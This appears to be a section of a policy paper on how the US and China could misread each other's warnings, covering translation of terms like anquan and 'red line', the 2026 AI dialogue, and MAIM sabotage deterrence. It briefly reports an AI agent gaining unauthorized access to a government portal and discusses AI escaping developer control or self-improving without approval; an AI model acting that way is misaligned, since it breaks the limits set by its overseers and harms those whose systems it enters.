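The negotiators on both sides probably understood each other well, and the ambiguity was mainly for their publics. It let Jiang claim an apology that President George W. Bush could deny having given. A more exact translation would have forced one of them to give way publicly and might have kept the crew in China longer.

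The phrase "very sorry" worked only because the two governments did not need to agree on what it meant. China had to release 24 people, and anyone could see whether it had done so. With a warning against future conduct, however, the rival has to know what to avoid.

The letter also left the dispute unresolved. The United States resumed its surveillance flights within weeks. China returned the EP-3 in pieces that July, asked for about $1 million in costs, and rejected an American offer of $34,567. Kamphausen and Rausch (2023), in the introduction to *China's Military Decision-making in Times of Crisis and Conflict*, report that Beijing still holds the United States responsible for the collision. They add that Beijing still believes the 1999 US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington calls an accident, was deliberate.

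The collision happened because the United States wanted to gather intelligence near China, China wanted it to stop, and two aircraft flew too close together. The governments disagreed about whether the United States had the right to make such flights, and a better translation would not have prevented the collision or settled that disagreement.

### Milley's calls to Li Zuocheng

In October 2020 American intelligence reports indicated that China feared an attack by the United States. General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, on 30 October, four days before the US presidential election, to tell him that no attack was coming. Milley gave Li the same assurance on 8 January 2021, two days after supporters of President Donald Trump stormed the Capitol.

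The journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa revealed the calls in their book *Peril* (2021), and Milley described them to the Senate that September. According to the book, American exercises in the South China Sea had alarmed China, and Trump's hostile language had increased that alarm. Press reports had also claimed that Washington was considering drone strikes on islands that China held there. Hu, the same editor who later threatened Australia, suggested on Twitter that Trump might order such an attack to help him win reelection.

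RAND's advice to discount Hu's threats would have misled analysts here if they had also applied it to his fears. Hu did not speak for the government, but his tweet matched a concern that American intelligence attributed to Beijing. On 29 October China's defense ministry said Secretary of Defense Mark Esper had sent word that the reports were false and that the United States did not want a military crisis.

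Milley testified that he was certain Trump did not intend to attack China, and no plan for such an attack has become public. Beijing therefore seems to have misread ordinary military activity and election-year rhetoric as preparations for war. The intelligence reports behind this account remain secret, so outsiders can't judge how widespread the fear was among Chinese leaders or whether some of them exaggerated it.

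The January call took place soon after the attack on the Capitol, but Milley testified that China had requested it on 31 December, a week before the attack. The attack therefore did not prompt the request, though it may have changed what the generals discussed.

In October, China could watch American ships and aircraft but could not see that Trump had given no order to attack, so a better translation would not have helped much. Chinese officers may also have looked for a message in the exercises because PLA textbooks treat exercises as a form of weishe. A simpler explanation is that any military planner might worry about exercises near their forces during a tense election.

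Milley reportedly told Li Zuocheng that an American attack would not come as a surprise, but this assurance was hard to verify. A Chinese officer had reason to doubt it, because surprise remains valuable in PLA doctrine even after open warnings. Godwin and Miller point out that forces China mobilizes as a warning can also carry out a surprise attack, and Milley could not prove that American forces were any different.

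Li Zuocheng also had to decide whether Milley spoke for Trump. Milley said he had coordinated the calls with the offices of Esper and his successor, Acting Secretary Christopher Miller. Miller later said he had not authorized the January call. A general's assurance may even alarm a listener who suspects that the general is worried about his own president. According to *Peril*, Li Zuocheng still seemed uneasy in January.

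### The balloon and the refused call

A large Chinese balloon entered American airspace over Alaska on 28 January 2023. People in Montana saw it several days later, and the Pentagon announced that it was a surveillance balloon. China's foreign ministry said that it was a civilian airship used mainly for weather research and that winds had blown it off course. The ministry expressed regret for the airship's "unintended entry".

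China said the balloon was civilian and expressed regret with the word *yihan*, which admits no fault. American officials did not believe the explanation. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing, and on 4 February an American fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina. Marco Rubio, then a senator, said China had flown it over the country on purpose to make the United States look weak.

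Later evidence supports part of each account. American officials still say the craft was a spy balloon. But in June 2023 the Pentagon said it had not collected intelligence while crossing the United States, and President Joe Biden said it had blown off course. Milley later said winds could plausibly explain its route. China probably lied about the balloon's purpose but may have told the truth about its course. If so, Rubio mistook an accident for a deliberate signal.

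Again, the main difficulty was that Americans could see the balloon but did not know who had chosen its route or why. The general in charge of North American air defense admitted that his forces had failed to detect earlier Chinese balloons as they flew over. Without knowing about those flights, the public could not tell whether this one was unusual or a routine operation that had gone wrong.

Immediately after the shootdown, the Pentagon requested a call between Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin and China's defense minister, Wei Fenghe. China refused. Its defense ministry said that by shooting down the balloon, the United States had failed to create a proper atmosphere for talks between the two militaries.

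The refusal fitted an established pattern. When the two defense ministries set up a direct telephone link in 2008, they agreed that either side could propose a time and topic for a call and the other could decline. China suspended the link later that year and again in 2010, both times over American arms sales to Taiwan. It also suspended several military dialogues in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan.

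According to Kamphausen and Rausch, American officials want such contacts to keep accidents from growing into wars, while Chinese officials suspect that rules for managing close encounters would legitimize the American operations they want to stop. They add that China may also see some advantage in leaving a crisis unresolved. They support this with a Chinese scholar's claim that "crisis escalation is often the only way to resolve a crisis", but the claim comes from an article about Taiwan and does not show that Chinese leaders agree.

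This explanation fits American surveillance flights near China better than it fits the balloon, which was a Chinese craft in American airspace. Taking a call about the balloon would not have endorsed any American operation near China, but Wei would have had to discuss an embarrassing flight with the country that had just shot it down. Refusing the call allowed Beijing to protest without defending its story in detail, though Americans could reasonably conclude that China cared little about preventing accidents.

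Kamphausen and Rausch go too far when they describe Beijing as fundamentally uninterested in communication channels and other measures to reduce miscalculation. Li Zuocheng took Milley's call in October 2020, and China asked for another two months later. China may talk when it fears an attack but refuse when talking would look like accepting American conduct. Two episodes are too few to establish this, but they do show that a refused call does not prove China wants the crisis to get worse.

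## Terms that change meaning between English and Chinese AI statements

The ambiguity of "very sorry" helped end the 2001 dispute, but a warning about AI could fail if its wording is ambiguous. Several words likely to appear in such a warning have broader meanings in Chinese than in English, or the two countries use them for different things.

### One word for accidents and attacks

English speakers usually use "safety" for protection from accidents and "security" for protection from deliberate attacks. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both. As Li explains, it means avoiding damage from any cause.

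Suppose one American official says that Washington will respond to an "AI safety incident", meaning a model that escapes its developers' control. Another says it will respond to an "AI security incident", meaning an attack that uses AI. A translator could render both phrases as *rengong zhineng anquan shijian* (人工智能安全事件). A Chinese reader would understand that harm involving AI would bring a response, but not whether the harm had to be intentional. The reader therefore couldn't tell whether China could avoid a response by ordering its hackers not to attack, or whether an accident at a Chinese laboratory, which no order can rule out, would also bring one.

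In September 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published a framework for governing AI in Chinese and English. The committee translated *anquan* as "safety" in the title, although it translates the same word as "security" in its own name. The framework's list of "safety risks" includes both unreliable model behavior and the use of AI in automated cyberattacks. An American who associates AI safety with laboratory accidents could miss that the framework also covers attacks.

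A change that is obvious in English can also disappear in Chinese. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to show that it was prioritizing crime and national security. The two names would have the same literal Chinese translation.

Li attributes the breadth of *anquan*, like that of *weishe*, to a holistic philosophy in which accidents and attacks are often intertwined and a government should manage them together. China has built institutions on this idea. When its new national security council first met in April 2014, it announced 11 areas of security, most of them nonmilitary, including the economy, culture and the political system.

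This broad idea of national security could affect the AI incident channel the two governments agreed on in September 2026. At the talks before the summit, the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). An American official would probably think of attacks on power grids or help with biological weapons. A Chinese official could reasonably add a foreign model that spreads political criticism of the Communist Party.

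Spanish also uses one word, *seguridad*, for both safety and security, so Chinese philosophy is probably not needed to explain why *anquan* (安全) has both meanings. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* discusses *incidentes de seguridad* at AI companies, which an English translator could render as either "safety incidents" or "security incidents". Chinese writers can also be more specific, using *shigu* (事故) for an accident, *gongji* (攻击) for an attack and *shikong* (失控) for a loss of control.

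Some AI incidents also fit the Chinese word better than either English one. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) recounts that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal in June 2026. The incident was both a failure of control for OpenAI and a break-in for Australia. A threshold that covered only "security" would leave the two governments arguing over which description was correct.

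### Red lines and bottom lines

In English-language diplomacy, a "red line" is usually a limit that one government sets for another. President Barack Obama used the phrase in 2012 about chemical weapons in Syria. When he did not order a military strike after a chemical attack there the following year, critics said he had damaged American credibility.

The Chinese equivalent of "red line", *hongxian* (红线), can be just as confrontational. When they met in Lima in November 2024, Xi told Biden that China had four red lines the United States must not challenge: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political path and system, and its right to development. But Chinese officials also use *hongxian* for limits on their own conduct, such as the minimum area of farmland the country must preserve.

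*Dixian* (底线), or "bottom line", is the least that someone will accept. The English phrase is weaker because it can also mean a company's profit or the main point of an argument. An American who read that AI touched China's "bottom line" might not recognize the statement as a warning.

Sun, who called the Lima agreement on nuclear weapons a red line, wants the two countries to identify "mutually acceptable red lines" for AI in nuclear command systems. He thinks a complete ban is unrealistic and that both sides should consider the possible benefits of using AI in these systems. A red line in this sense is a rule that two governments negotiate and both obey.

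Scientists have used the phrase in a similar way. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers meeting in Beijing signed a statement on AI "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. They were proposing common rules and had no power to threaten anyone. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) also uses "bottom lines" cooperatively, describing a shared understanding of them as one of the May summit's main results on AI.

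In the PLA National Defense University's advice on threats, however, the bottom line (*dixian*) is a limit for the opponent. So neither *dixian* nor *hongxian* (red line) alone shows how forceful a statement is. The reader has to check whose conduct the statement limits, who issued it and whether crossing the line brings a penalty. An American who heard a Chinese scholar propose AI red lines could mistake a suggestion for an ultimatum. Chinese officials are less likely to mistake an American ultimatum for a suggestion, because they know from their own leader's usage that a red line can be a warning.

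Xi's red line on development may matter more for AI than any limit Chinese scholars have proposed for the technology. Beijing could argue that American restrictions on advanced chips cross that line. Washington describes the restrictions as protection for its own security and would not expect China to consider them as serious a provocation as support for Taiwan's independence. The phrase "right to development" is easy to translate, but it does not specify how severe a restriction would have to be before China responded, or what the response would be.

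Liu Chong, the CICIR researcher who asked American companies to disclose more about AI risks, doubts that a red line is the right tool because, he argues, no single threshold can divide safe technology from unsafe. He would instead have the two countries describe how a risk is changing and match it to a level of response.

There is a good case for a graduated scale, because AI abilities usually improve by degrees and the same model can be harmless in a closed test but dangerous with internet access. The scale could, for example, call for an exchange of information when models begin to help inexperienced hackers, an urgent warning when an agent breaks into a foreign network, and a shutdown when its developers cannot stop it. Governments would not have to agree on exactly when a technology became unsafe.

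But a scale needs agreed terms for every level, so it creates more translation problems than a single threshold does. A rival could also stay just below each level while its abilities grew. In an emergency plan, "response" means dealing with the danger, perhaps jointly, while in a deterrent threat it means punishing the country that caused it. Liu's proposal fits the first meaning much better, so it could help manage incidents without showing either government what its rival would retaliate against.

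### Strategic stability and arms races

A government might also say that it will not accept AI systems that threaten "strategic stability". American nuclear specialists generally use the term for a situation in which neither side has much incentive to launch a nuclear attack or build more weapons. Stability in this sense depends on the two countries' forces, and it weakens if their missiles cannot survive an attack or if defenses might stop the missiles that do.

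According to Li, many Chinese speakers use the term to mean political trust and respect between countries. He noted in 2015 that Chinese and American experts sometimes ended up in separate discussions, one about the whole relationship and the other about weapons.

In Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, a Chinese arms control expert describes two schools of thought on strategic stability. The first, which the author associates with Men Honghua of Tongji University, treats stability as the product of many factors, of which nuclear weapons are only one. It has wide influence among international relations scholars and foreign policy practitioners. The second, which includes the author and the military scholar Lu Yin, uses the narrower nuclear definition and has less academic influence. An American who discusses strategic stability with Chinese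 nuclear experts may therefore learn a definition that China's diplomats do not use.

The leaders' own phrase seems to use the broad meaning of "strategic stability". After the May 2026 summit, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) reported that the two presidents added "respect" to the basis in September. Respect, fairness and reciprocity are qualities of a relationship, and a nuclear planner could not use them to decide whether a missile defense system was destabilizing.

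The White House reported that in September Trump had "advocated for trilateral arms control negotiations" with Russia and China, in a passage reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese text of the eight points of consensus contains nothing similar. The two accounts are compatible, because the White House did not claim that Xi had agreed. But an American who took "strategic stability" to mean a commitment to negotiate over weapons would be disappointed.

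Some American analysts focus on Beijing's motives rather than the phrase's definition. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) interprets Xi's emphasis on the phrase as an attempt to extend the trade truce and gain time and strategic space. On this reading, Americans would be wary of the offer even if the phrase were translated exactly.

The broad and narrow meanings of "strategic stability" would produce different thresholds for AI. Under the narrow meaning, an AI system that helped locate another country's missile submarines might threaten strategic stability. Under the broad meaning, a new ban on chip sales could threaten it, because a ban damages trust. China could accuse the United States of breaking a promise of stability that American officials did not think applied to trade.

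Even experts who share the narrow definition of strategic stability disagree about whether to accept what it requires. The Brookings author accepts the original Western theory and concludes that the United States is abandoning strategic stability by developing the Golden Dome missile defense system. Guo Xiaobing, a Chinese researcher cited in the essay, points out that Washington has for the first time openly aimed such a system at countries of comparable strength. Some Americans reply that the United States should not accept being vulnerable to Chinese retaliation, partly because that might encourage China to be more aggressive with conventional forces.

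Americans associate the term "arms race" with mutual fear, while Chinese speakers associate it with hegemony. According to Li, a country seeking hegemony has to compete over numbers because it cannot tolerate a rival with a larger arsenal, whereas a country that only wants security can stop building once its force can survive an attack.

By that test, American statements about AI make the United States sound as if it is racing for hegemony. Berkowitz reports that Trump has said beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race, and Bessent called keeping the US lead "of utmost importance." American officials may believe that only a lead will keep their country safe, but Li's distinction hardly allows for security that depends on staying ahead.

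If China promised not to join an AI arms race but kept training larger models to catch up, the promise could cause the same misunderstanding as its nuclear pledge.

### Two accounts of the September summit

Each government published its own English version of the AI agreement from the September 2026 Washington summit, so readers can compare the two directly. The quotations in the table come from ChinaTechNews and Tulsa Today.

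| Subject | White House, 25 September | State Council of China, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Topic | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
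| Choice of term | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No equivalent |

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes the channel as being for "AI-related incidents", which is slightly broader than "AI incidents" because AI might play only a small part in a related incident. Chinese uses the same phrase for both, *rengong zhineng shijian* (人工智能事件). Xinhua's Chinese version calls the talks the *Zhong-Mei rengong zhineng duihua* (中美人工智能对话), using the ordinary term for artificial intelligence, *rengong zhineng*. The texts are otherwise so similar that officials probably worked from a common draft.

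Before the summit, Trump told the UN on 22 September that "artificial intelligence" undervalued the technology and that he hoped other countries would adopt "super intelligence", according to the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. After meeting Xi, he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the change. NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks* notes that China has not explicitly confirmed this.

On 26 September, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the US use of "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Xinhua's Chinese report, a spokesperson answered that China attached importance to the American position and respected the American *tifa* (*zunzhong mei fang de tifa*, 尊重美方的提法). A *tifa* is a way of putting something, often an official formulation. Xinhua's English report, *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), translates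 this as China "respects their choice of the term". Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'* uses "the phrase used by the US side".

Both translations are fair, and China does not adopt the name in either. The spokesperson kept saying "artificial intelligence" and added that the parties could discuss the matter and seek consensus as the technology developed. That suggests they had not yet reached consensus, which is hard to reconcile with the American claim that both leaders had agreed on the term. Two days later, another foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, referred to the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

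Beijing understood what Washington wanted and politely declined without an argument. The risk is that American officials who know only their own side's account may believe China has accepted a common vocabulary.

The governments also disagreed about the purpose of the talks. Guo called them an "important pathway" toward AI that benefits everyone and said the UN should have a central role in governing it. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Both men understood what "global governance" meant but disagreed about whether to pursue it.

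### What a threshold on "super intelligence" would cover

AI researchers used the term "superintelligence" long before Trump adopted the name, generally to mean a system that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. If that meaning applied, a threshold on super intelligence would cover a small number of extremely advanced projects.

The Trump administration seems to use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Trump presented it as a more accurate name for the same technology. Lee and Hedlin report that the Commerce Department's center for testing AI models now has the phrase in its name, although it tests existing models. However, the White House said the term would describe "the applicable emerging technologies". "Applicable" might add nothing, or it might exclude simpler forms of AI, such as the software that filters junk email.

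English readers can sometimes tell the political name from the technical term by its spacing or capital letters, but this is already unreliable. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency, quotes Bessent describing a "dialogue with China on SI" and explains the initials as "superintelligence", in one word. Chinese has no capital letters or spaces between words, and the literal translation of the name Trump uses, *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能), is also the established translation of the technical term.

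Suppose Washington warned that it would respond to any "SI attack" on American infrastructure, meaning any attack that relied on AI. Chinese officials who understood *chaoji zhineng* in the technical sense could conclude that the warning concerned a future technology. They might then allow an attack with existing AI tools and be surprised by the response.

Suppose Washington said it would not let China develop super intelligence first, and meant only a system that surpassed humans. If Beijing read the term as broadly as the American government itself uses it, the demand would cover China's entire AI industry. China might have been willing to discuss the narrower limit, but it would see the broader one as an order to remain backward, and as confirming the belief that American AI policy is about hegemony.

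A translator who noticed the problem could write *rengong zhineng* (artificial intelligence) instead, but would then be deciding the scope of another government's threat. Washington could solve most of this by defining the scope as a number of calculations or a particular use, such as attacks on power grids, and leaving the disputed term out of the sentence that makes the threat. The difficulty remains only if the administration prefers to keep the scope vague or its departments have not agreed on it.

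### Hawkish and softened translations

Translators also have to choose how threatening a phrase should sound. RAND's October 2025 study, *Stabilising the US-China Rivalry*, criticized several influential China specialists for making Chinese statements sound more aggressive than they were. The South China Morning Post described the study's findings in an article that Pearls and Irritations republished as *'Hawkish' interpretations rise as US-China discourse gets lost in translation*.

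RAND's analysts compared specialists' translations and arguments with the Chinese originals and their context. In one case, Rush Doshi, later an official in the Biden White House, had translated *xianshouqi* (先手棋) as "offensive moves" in a 2021 book and used the phrase as evidence that Beijing had adopted a more assertive strategy. RAND preferred "taking the initiative". The expression comes from board games, and in Go a *xianshou* move is one that the opponent has to answer. RAND's translation is closer, but Doshi's has some basis because forcing a reply puts pressure on an opponent.

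In a 2012 speech, Xi called China's contradictions with Western countries *feichang jianrui* (非常尖锐). RAND suggests translating this as "very acute" or "very pointed" and notes that Xi was discussing ideology and political systems, not war. It objects to a 2022 article by Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Trump, and two co-authors, who took the phrase to mean "violent". But they were apparently relying on a PLA textbook's explanation of Xi's words. If so, the aggressive interpretation may have started with the Chinese military, and an American reader had some reason to take it seriously.

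The newspaper's account omits the number of translations checked and the error rate. The examples therefore show that experts who read Chinese can choose harsher words than the original requires, but not how often they do. RAND also accused the specialists of relying on a narrow set of sources, and a critic who picks out their most questionable translations risks relying on a similarly narrow sample.

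The article also gives an example in which the translation changed who seemed responsible for events. In 2023 a camera recorded Xi talking to President Vladimir Putin as Xi left the Kremlin. Pottinger and Mike Gallagher, a former congressman, translated him as saying that the world was undergoing changes unseen for a century and that "we are the ones driving these changes together". In a more literal translation, Xi says that something is part of those changes and proposes that the two countries promote it together. It is unclear from the clip what he was referring to.

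Official translators can also err by softening a warning. In January 2025 Foreign Minister Wang Yi told the new secretary of state, Marco Rubio, to *hao zi wei zhi* (好自为之), according to the Chinese account of their call. As a warning, the phrase means roughly "behave or face the consequences". The foreign ministry translated it as "I hope you will act accordingly", and Rubio later denied that Wang had warned him. Chinese readers thus saw a stern warning that the official English text barely conveyed.

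That October, an unnamed American official told the Financial Times that the Chinese trade negotiator Li Chenggang had threatened the United States with "hellfire". Chinese social media users guessed that he had used the idiom *wan huo zi fen* (玩火自焚), meaning that people who play with fire get burned, but no transcript has confirmed this. If they were right, a stock phrase from the milder end of China's scale of warnings reached the American public as an extraordinary threat. Trade talks resumed in Malaysia later that month, so the mistake, if it was one, did little lasting damage.

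## How each side could misread a declared AI threshold

Even if an AI threshold were translated perfectly, the other government would still have to work out what it was being told to do. Complying with a warning not to begin a project means waiting, while complying with a warning to stop one means backing down. In AI, the first kind of demand can become the second as both countries continue their work.

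### From deterrence to compellence within months

Whether a threshold deters or compels depends on how far the rival has progressed with the forbidden work. If the rival has already finished the model, it may have to delete it, and no outsider could confirm that every copy was gone.

Suppose Washington declares that China must not train a model with more than a certain amount of computation. Suppose also that the largest Chinese training run uses a quarter of that amount, and that this figure doubles every six months. At first the threat is deterrence, and China gives up almost nothing by complying. A year later, Chinese developers have reached the limit and bought the chips for a larger run. If they have started that run, the same declaration now requires them to stop it. Any fixed limit on a growing activity has this problem.

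American officials who missed the change could believe they were still asking for restraint, and take a slow and expensive shutdown for defiance.

The two governments could also disagree about what the status quo is. In a territorial dispute it is a line on a map, but in AI it could be today's level of ability or today's rate of improvement. An American official could say a freeze preserves the status quo, since nobody would have to give up a model they already had. A Chinese official could answer that China had been catching up and that a freeze would keep it behind. Li argued that deterrence and compellence are hard to tell apart in small conflicts where nobody agrees on who moved first. That argument is stronger for AI, because the two sides could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a freeze changes the status quo.

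### What MAIM threatens

MAIM is probably the most widely discussed proposal for deterring bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes increasingly severe steps a state could take against a rival's AI project. The state would first spy on the project, then use hackers or insiders to covertly sabotage training. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply, physically attack the building, or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

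They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", their name for fully autonomous AI research and development. In their example, a developer builds one AI system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, then makes 10,000 copies and has them design their successors. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

MAIM is deterrence when states use it to warn a rival not to start a recursion. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that they don't have to rely on spies alone. That is compellence, because a state that had kept inspectors out would have to let them in.

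They add that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". Whether a state has crossed such a limit depends on its rival's progress as well as its own. China could cross it without doing anything new if American progress stalled, and an American laboratory could cross it by keeping its usual pace while Chinese developers ran short of chips.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that this mistakes self-defense for aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the one coercing others. A threat can be both defensive and coercive. Kennedy's blockade of Cuba had a defensive purpose, and it still compelled the Soviet Union to remove its missiles. A Chinese official who called an American sabotage threat coercive would be right,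 whatever Washington's motives.

### Whether anyone could tell that a rival had crossed the line

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the threshold. The rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the threshold. The state making the threat must be able to monitor the threshold and explain it clearly.

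MIRI finds that a recursion threshold meets these conditions poorly. Permitted work is very close to forbidden work, since a system that writes software on its own may need little change to do AI research. Automation also grows a little at a time, so a developer can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. A foreign intelligence service will know less about a new model than its developers, who cannot reliably predict what it will be able to do and often extend its abilities after training.

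For example, the Chinese company MiniMax said in March 2026 that its M2.7 model had handled an estimated 30 to 50 percent of the development workflow (Remler 2026, *Red Lines*). This is a company's claim about its own product, and the "workflow" may include a lot of routine work. But if the estimate is roughly right, MiniMax is somewhere between AI-assisted and fully autonomous research. A foreign government could not easily say how many more tasks MiniMax would have to hand over to AI before sabotage was justified.

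MIRI also finds the demand for inspections circular. Under MAIM, a state obtains inspections by threatening to punish its rival for crossing the threshold, but it needs those inspections to detect a crossing. It could instead threaten other targets, such as ordinary data centers, but the rival would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threshold is clear enough. They argue that disruption would obviously be warranted if a huge number of AI systems were designing the next generation without human researchers. They add that, in most projections, this process takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.

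Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs precise thresholds. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has yet taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) means too little to work as a threshold. But they think continuing talks could clarify an imprecise threshold, and that if talks failed, limited early sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far.

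The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks. Governments do not accidentally black out a foreign country during routine work, so a vague threat against causing blackouts does not disrupt that work. But AI companies routinely automate more of their research, and a vague threat against doing so could apply to any of that automation. It is also unclear how many governments wanted to attack the grid before they were threatened.

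Sabotage can fail as a warning because the target may not recognize it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend developing cyberattacks that leave few signs, and point out that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide them. An engineer could blame a failed run on faulty software. To make the warning clear, the saboteur has to reveal itself and risk retaliation.

MIRI would set the threshold much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Foreign governments can observe factories and buildings far more easily than research methods. But both countries already have such facilities, so an early threshold would require them to stop or dismantle something, which is compellence rather than deterrence. The thresholds that would still be deterrence are the hardest to monitor. A limit on data centers somewhat larger than any now running might be a middle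 position, but it would no longer be a deterrence threshold once someone built one that large.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr doubts that a decisive moment will arrive at all. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields. He thinks this will calm leaders, because no single moment will offer anyone total dominance. The political scientist Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She considers a long, ambiguous period before AGI the main source of danger, because governments would have more time to misjudge each other. Mazarr is probably right that the motive for a surprise attack shrinks if no one step is decisive. But Kreps has the better argument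 about misreading, since slow progress gives a declared threshold more time to go out of date.

American strategists also disagree about which precautions look threatening. Mazarr wants both countries to promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and to hide, disperse and harden their own so that an attack would fail. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient. But Hendrycks and Khoja would take heavy hardening as confirmation of belligerent intentions if the rival also refused to negotiate or allow inspections. If Washington followed the RAND advice, Chinese officials who had studied MAIM could conclude that it was preparing a bid for dominance. They could make this mistake without any difference of language or culture, because the two American schools already interpret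 hardening differently.

### Technical lag as a danger in itself

According to Li, American analysts usually look for a threat, meaning an enemy with the ability and the intention to do harm. Chinese analysts more often look for a challenge, meaning a situation in which China is vulnerable, even if the cause lies inside China. One such situation is "technical lagging", which can result from slow Chinese progress even if no foreign government is planning anything. A 2008 Chinese defense white paper listed developed countries' economic, scientific and military superiority among the country's challenges.

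An American analyst could think a limit on AI made both countries safer by removing a dangerous project, while a Chinese analyst who used Li's approach would ask what condition the limit left China in. If China had to stop while behind, the limit would prolong a condition that Beijing had officially described as a danger. Li reports that China launched its 863 Program for advanced technology in 1986 in response to the same worry about a widening gap.

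Li wrote in 2015 and took his examples from weapons, so his account does not show what Chinese officials think about AI now. Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, writes that from China's perspective, American technology restrictions are an attempt to contain its AI development, preserve US hegemony and deny China its legitimate right to progress. Xiao Qian works at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and favors cooperation with the United States, so officials who are more suspicious of Washington probably view the restrictions at least as negatively.

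The fear of falling behind may not apply to every kind of AI. Mazarr cites reports that Chinese experts do not see a moment of strategic defeat approaching, and that they value the spread of AI through the economy as much as the power of the best models. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that influential people in China seem more skeptical than Americans that language models will grow into superintelligence. China's leaders might therefore think they would lose little from a ban on automated AI research alone. They could also look for another motive if Washington pushed hard to forbid something they did not expect to work.

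### When a rival would comply

A simple calculation shows how much these interpretations matter. Suppose a rival compares what it loses by complying with what it expects to lose by refusing. It complies if

C + (1 − a)L < pH

where C is the cost of complying with the demand, and a is the rival's estimate of the probability that the demands will then end. L is what it would lose from further demands. On the other side, p is the chance that the threatener carries out its threat, and H is the harm that would do.

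The table uses invented numbers, with L fixed at 60 and H at 100.

| What the rival believes | C | a | p | Cost of complying | Expected cost of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This is probably the last demand | 20 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 26 | 50 | Complies |
| More demands will probably follow | 20 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 56 | 50 | Refuses |
| The threat is mostly talk | 20 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 26 | 20 | Refuses |
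| Falling behind is a danger in itself | 45 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 51 | 50 | Refuses |
| A harsher threat means more demands later | 20 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 62 | 60 | Refuses |

In the first two rows, the demand, the punishment and the chance of punishment are the same, so the rival changes its answer only because it trusts the assurance less. With these numbers, it switches when *a* falls to 0.5.

An American official who saw the refusal in the second row might conclude that the threat was too weak. Raising p to 0.6 would make the rival comply if nothing else changed, because 56 is less than 60. But if the tougher language also convinced the rival that more demands were coming, and so lowered a to 0.3, the rival would still refuse. A stronger threat helps when the rival doubts the threat, but it can backfire when the rival doubts the promise.

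The formula also clarifies a RAND objection to MAIM. Rehman and colleagues argue that giving up an AI program is about as bad for a state as losing it to sabotage. In that case C equals H, and the state refuses whenever sabotage is less than certain, even if it fully trusts the assurance. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that states could threaten only especially risky methods, such as a recursion. This would reduce C, since the rival would give up one way of doing research rather than its whole program. It works only if the rival can tell which methods are safe.

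The formula assumes that only a state that complies will face further demands, but a state that refuses may face them too. If further demands are equally likely in both cases, a doesn't affect the decision. Governments also don't put numbers on such judgments, and their leaders may care more about humiliation at home than about anything in the formula. The calculation shows how a misreading could change a decision, but it doesn't estimate how likely such a change is.

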